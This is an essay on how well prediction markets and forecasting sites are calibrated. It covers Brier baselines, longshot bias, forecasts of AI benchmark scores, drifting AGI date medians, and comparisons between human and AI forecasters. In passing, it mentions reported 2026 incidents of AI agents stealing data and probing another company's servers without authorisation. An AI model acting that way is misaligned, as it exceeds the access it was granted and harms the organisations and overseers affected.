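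Finally, a forecaster's Brier score should be compared with a baseline. If a share *f* of questions resolve Yes, always answering *f* gives a Brier score of *f*(1 − *f*). In a Metaculus tournament in early 2026, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved Yes, so always answering 33% would have scored 0.221, which is harder to beat than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A fairer baseline would use the share from earlier questions, because nobody knew the final share when the tournament began.

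It takes a large sample to tell whether prices for rare events are accurate. If two of 100 unrelated contracts priced at 5 cents pay out, the price looks more than twice as high as it should be. But even if each contract had exactly a 5% chance of paying out, two or fewer would do so about 12% of the time.

### Calibration on the main venues

The broadest check of Polymarket is *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis on 188,509 resolved markets and about 1.9 million daily prices up to December 2025. It gives the prices a Brier skill score of 0.398. A skill score normally measures the percentage by which a forecast's Brier score is lower than that of a base-rate forecast, so the prices' error was about 40% lower than the baseline's. The skill score was highest for politics (0.565) and lowest for sport (0.264).

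The same prices were somewhat too close to 50%. The thesis measures this with a calibration slope, the multiplier on the logarithm of a price's odds that best fits the outcomes. A slope of 1 needs no correction, and Polymarket's was 1.112. Leaving aside any general tilt towards Yes or No, a 10% price corresponds to a chance of about 8%, and a 5% price to about 3.6%.

The correction is larger for distant events. On Kalshi, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* finds an average slope of 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closes and 1.32 more than a month before. With a slope of 1.32, a price of 10% corresponds to a probability of about 5%. But the slope varies so much by subject that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. Political prices between two days and a month from closing had a slope of 1.83, while weather prices in the last hour had a slope of 0.69, which means they were too extreme.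 The data have no separate category for AI, so they don't show which correction AI prices need.

Bürgi and colleagues checked 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, using 156,986 Yes prices and the matching No prices. People who paid 10 cents or less for a contract lost more than 60% of their money after fees. Buyers of 5-cent contracts would lose about that much if the contracts won only 2% of the time. Unlikely events were overpriced in busy markets as well as quiet ones. The usual explanation is that traders' money is locked up for years, but that can't account for this overpricing because all of the prices date from the last ten days before closing. Bürgi and colleagues can reproduce the pattern in a model where traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small chances.

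Whether Polymarket also overprices unlikely events depends on what one averages. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) used records of 588 million trades up to March 2026 to calculate what buyers would have earned, before fees, by holding each contract until it resolved. Their third calculation grouped related contracts, such as those on all the candidates in one election, into events.

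| What counts equally | Return on contracts under 10 cents | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Each market | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% |
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% |

Cheap contracts did worse in events that listed many contracts, which dominate the first average. They also did worse in events where traders spent the most on them, which dominate the second. Buying the cheap contracts in a typical event would have made a small profit.

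Buyers can lose money on average even when prices are too low on average. In the calculation that counts each market equally, contracts under 10 cents won 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. Two invented markets show how this can happen. In the first, contracts cost 1 cent and never win, so buyers lose 100% and the price is 1 point too high. In the second, contracts cost 8 cents and win 10% of the time, so buyers gain 25% and the price is 2 points too low. Across the two markets, the average return is −37.5%, yet contracts win half a point more often than their prices imply. To correct a probability, a reader therefore needs the error in percentage points rather than the loss per dollar.

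There is less evidence for the other two venues. Manifold's final prices on outside events were close to calibrated in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's data. Metaculus' community prediction has finished in the top ten of the site's leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. That is a strong record against other members, but a leaderboard rank doesn't measure whether events given a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

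These results can't be used to rank the four venues, because their questions differ in difficulty and Asterisk's essayist found too little overlap to compare Kalshi and Polymarket with Manifold or Metaculus. He compared markets within each exchange instead, after narrowing about 194,000 markets to 5,703 resolved ones on subjects he considered useful. Higher-volume markets were more accurate only among those that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. Markets on the useful subjects have not become more accurate since early 2025.

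### What the records on AI contain

Polymarket's technology category is the largest record that includes AI. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe count 3,656 resolved markets in it, less than 1% of their total. With each market weighted equally, contracts priced under 10 cents lost 20.7% and those at 90 cents or more earned 0.8%. With each dollar weighted equally, the cheap contracts lost 18.9%, but that estimate's margin of error includes zero. There are about four contracts per event, so the number of independent tests is closer to 1,000 than to 3,656. The category covers technology in general, and the published results don't separate AI from the rest.

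Metaculus has figures for AI questions alone, but they date from 2023. They cover 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones. Metaculus lists the subjects as AI capabilities, funding, laws, company strategies, the popularity of research fields, adoption, export bans and hardware. It doesn't say how many questions fall under each, and the behaviour of AI systems isn't on the list. The AI contracts that Asterisk counted on the real-money exchanges are about leaderboards.

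Readers can find a track record for technology, for AI in general and, with some work, for leaderboards. These sources have no separate count for AI behaviour, so a venue being "well calibrated on AI" is almost no evidence about whether its 7% for a theft of model weights is reliable. The Moltbook lawsuit contract is also a poor test of forecasts about AI behaviour, because any human could make it resolve Yes.

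### How good a score of 0.207 is

Metaculus argues that a score of 0.207 is clearly better than chance. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will score worse than that on any question with a true chance between about 30% and 70%, so even the best forecasters score poorly on hard questions. Metaculus also simulated a perfectly calibrated community prediction on the same 64 questions, and it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

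This is good evidence that the forecasts were not badly calibrated, but weaker evidence that they added much, because 0.25 is the score for answering 50% to every question, without even knowing that most resolve No. About 70% of questions across Metaculus resolve No. If the AI questions had the same split, always answering 30% would have scored 0.210, almost the same as the community's 0.207. If 40% of them resolved Yes, always answering 40% would have scored 0.240, and the community would have beaten that comfortably. The published summary doesn't give the share that resolved Yes, so it is uncertain how much these forecasts improved on a simple base rate.

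The site's more elaborate combination did better, at 0.182. It gave more weight to members with good records and pushed the result away from 50%. That score would beat either baseline, and it suggests that the members knew more than the plain median reflected.

For numerical questions, Metaculus used a score that treats a forecast as a long list of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each possible threshold, and averages their Brier scores. The community scored 0.096 (lower is better), compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the permitted range. The gap is almost certainly too wide to be luck. But an even spread is a very easy baseline to beat, since nobody who had seen a graph of past results would forecast that way. Extending the recent trend would have been a fairer baseline. Peter Mühlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus, added that the community had been overconfident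 on the AI questions with the worst results, giving ranges that were too narrow.

### Forecasts of test scores

Most resolved forecasts about AI with published numbers concern performance on tests. In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a forecasting contest that included MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters expected the best model to solve 12.7% of the problems by June 2022, and many considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model solved about 50% that month.

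The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts has since made similar forecasts. One was for the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, and another was for METR's time horizon at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%.

| Forecast | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, by June 2022 | 12.7% | About 50% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, for 2026 | 14% | 33% on one problem set |
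| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May |

The programming result is more than double the forecast, although the score could differ on another problem set, and which score counts depends on the question's rules. The time-horizon forecast was for the end of the year, so the May figure doesn't settle it, but the best horizon needed to grow by only another 18 minutes, or 10%, in the remaining seven months to reach the experts' median.

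Good medians are too low half the time, so a single low median isn't necessarily a mistake. The MATH forecast was more clearly wrong, because the result fell far outside the range that forecasters thought plausible. Checking medians alone requires counting how many results fall above and below them over many separate quantities. With good forecasts, nine or more of ten independent results would come in above the median only about 1% of the time, so such a result would be hard to attribute to luck.

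The quantities should not come from a list of famous surprises. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a pattern of experts underestimating AI. Another of its examples is a survey from mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT, in which experts expected it to take years for AI to be able to write a high-school history essay. The report uses these cases to illustrate unpredictability, so it did not need to include forecasts that were right or too high. A complete list of the questions forecasters were asked in 2022 might still show that they underestimated AI, though perhaps less strongly.

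This tendency is not a reason to raise every low probability about AI behaviour. Developers work hard to raise test scores, which rise as their models improve. A confirmed case of an agent stealing data also depends on what access people give the agent, how they monitor it and whether anyone publishes the evidence. The overpricing of cheap contracts on Kalshi suggests that low probabilities are instead too high. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger on questions about AI behaviour, so neither justifies a fixed correction.

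### When the median date keeps moving

Metaculus asks when someone will publicly announce the first "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass a particular list of tests. The community's median date was April 2027 in a copy of the question from August 2025, and August 2028 in a copy from July 2026. The date moved 16 months later in 11 months, which doesn't necessarily mean the first forecast was wrong.

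Much of that movement would have happened even if nobody had changed their view of AI progress. In August 2025 the median was 20 months away, which implies a chance of about 3.4% a month if an announcement was equally likely in every month. After 11 months without an announcement, the same monthly chance would put the median 20 months after July 2026, in March 2028. Only the remaining five months, from March to August 2028, would reflect a less optimistic view, equivalent to lowering the monthly chance to about 2.7%.

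The constant chance is assumed only for simplicity. If forecasters had expected the chance to rise steeply, an uneventful year should have moved the median less, and more of the delay would come from forecasters changing their minds. The people answering may also have changed. But good forecasters should still move their median somewhat later when the event hasn't happened yet, because the earliest dates have been ruled out.

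Following the probability for a fixed date, rather than the median, helps to find real errors. Ana's probability today for "by the end of 2028" should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to give next month. If she says 20% today but expects to say 30% next month whatever happens, she already has reason to say 30%. Her forecast may jump when news arrives, but nobody should be able to predict the direction.

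*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how forecasts often shift rapidly to earlier dates after a major model release. A single shift is reasonable if the model was better than expected. If nearly every release brings the date forward, forecasters are reacting too late, because they should have expected the next release to do the same.

Forecasts can also move too much. Let *p* be today's probability and *p*′ next month's. Because *p*′ equals *p* on average,

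E[(*p*′ − *p*)²] = *p*(1 − *p*) − E[*p*′(1 − *p*′)]

The left side is the average squared movement, and the right side is the average fall in uncertainty. If a good forecast starts at *p*, its squared movements until the answer is known should add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average. For a forecast that starts at 20%, that is 0.16. A forecast that goes from 20% to 60%, back to 20%, up to 60% again and finally to 0 has a total of 0.84, more than five times as much. Dramatic news could explain a total that high on one question, but if the average over many questions is far above the expected total, people are overreacting to headlines.

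Readers can't detect either error from two copies of a median date. A site could let them do so by publishing a monthly record of the probability for several fixed years and the number of people who updated their forecasts.

### Whether anyone saw the 2026 incidents coming

Forecasts made before the agent incidents of 2026 would test whether markets can warn of unauthorised behaviour. The Metaculus question about the theft of OpenAI's weights came too late for this, because forecasters can't have begun to answer it until they knew of the July attack on Hugging Face. Its 7% is their estimate for a possible consequence of that attack.

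A fair test would start with every question open at the end of June 2026 that an attack of that kind could have settled, including those that later resolved No. Looking only for a market that resembled the attack would repeat the problem of the famous surprises, because at least one of thousands of questions is likely to look prophetic. It is therefore still unclear whether any market gave a useful warning.

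An essay in Asterisk found 2,821 markets on risks such as wars and bank failures, and concluded that they help people follow a known danger but don't detect new ones. A story has to be quite large before enough people trade on it. When an AI agent probes another company's servers, only people at the companies involved could know about it for days or weeks, so markets are unlikely to give early warning.

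Thinly traded markets can also underestimate a widely discussed danger. In 2021, Kalshi ran weekly contracts on Covid, with an average volume of about $8,000. One was on whether cases in Germany would exceed 35,000 in the last week of December. It was priced at 3% a week before the Omicron variant arrived, and it resolved Yes. A 3% event can happen even when a market is well calibrated, but anyone reassured by that price would have been badly prepared.

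### People compared with AI forecasters

The most careful recent comparison of AI and professional forecasters comes from the Metaculus tournament of January to April 2026. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus selects for their forecasting records, and 173 AI systems answered questions on subjects from petrol prices to elections. Metaculus picked the ten best AI systems using one set of questions, then compared their combined forecast with the professionals' on 99 others, so that it would not pick systems for being lucky on those 99.

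The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome. A negative score means the AI team did worse.

| Period | AI team's score per question | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
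| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

On a yes-or-no question where the professionals gave the right answer a 60% probability, a score of −20 means the AI team gave it 49%, and a score of −1.25 means it gave 59%. The last two ranges don't overlap, so the improvement is probably real, even though each tournament used different questions. The remaining gap could easily be chance.

The AI systems had the advantage of later news, because they forecast in the last 90 minutes of the three days that the professionals had for each question. The professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every AI system. Combining ten AI systems gave better forecasts than the best one alone, but Metaculus found that adding more eventually made the combined forecasts worse.

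Other comparisons suggest a similar result, but on weaker evidence. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* concludes that the best people and the best AI systems perform too similarly to say which are better, partly because luck matters so much in a single Metaculus Cup. Only two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again midway through the summer contest.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes its system as "indistinguishable from superforecasters" on questions from ForecastBench, a running comparison of AI and human forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons and those generated from data series. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the objection. The point is still sound, because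 forecasting next month's commodity prices well is little evidence that a system can forecast the answer to a question that runs for three years.

None of these results is specific to AI behaviour. The Metaculus tournament included AI as one of 17 subjects and didn't report results for it separately. Its published example questions are about companies, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by March and whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May.

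Scott Alexander, who wrote the *Superforecasters* post, asked two AI systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by checks on data centres, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who supports a campaign for such a treaty, decided that the question was too unlike the ones on which the systems had proved themselves. He also noted that AI experts had sometimes predicted AI progress better than superforecasters had. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also warns that calibration on short-term questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on unprecedented events. But Alexander admits that it looks bad to reject a forecaster the first time it challenges one's own view. Readers can avoid this by deciding which kinds of question a forecaster's record covers before they see the forecast.

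AI forecasters could at least lengthen the record of forecasts about AI behaviour. The forecast that Alexander bought took five minutes and cost $8, so an organiser could get forecasts on 500 small questions about what agents will do in the next few months for $4,000. The systems would have to answer before the outcomes were known, because a model's training data may contain the answers to questions about past events. Paying people to settle the questions would probably cost far more than the forecasts.
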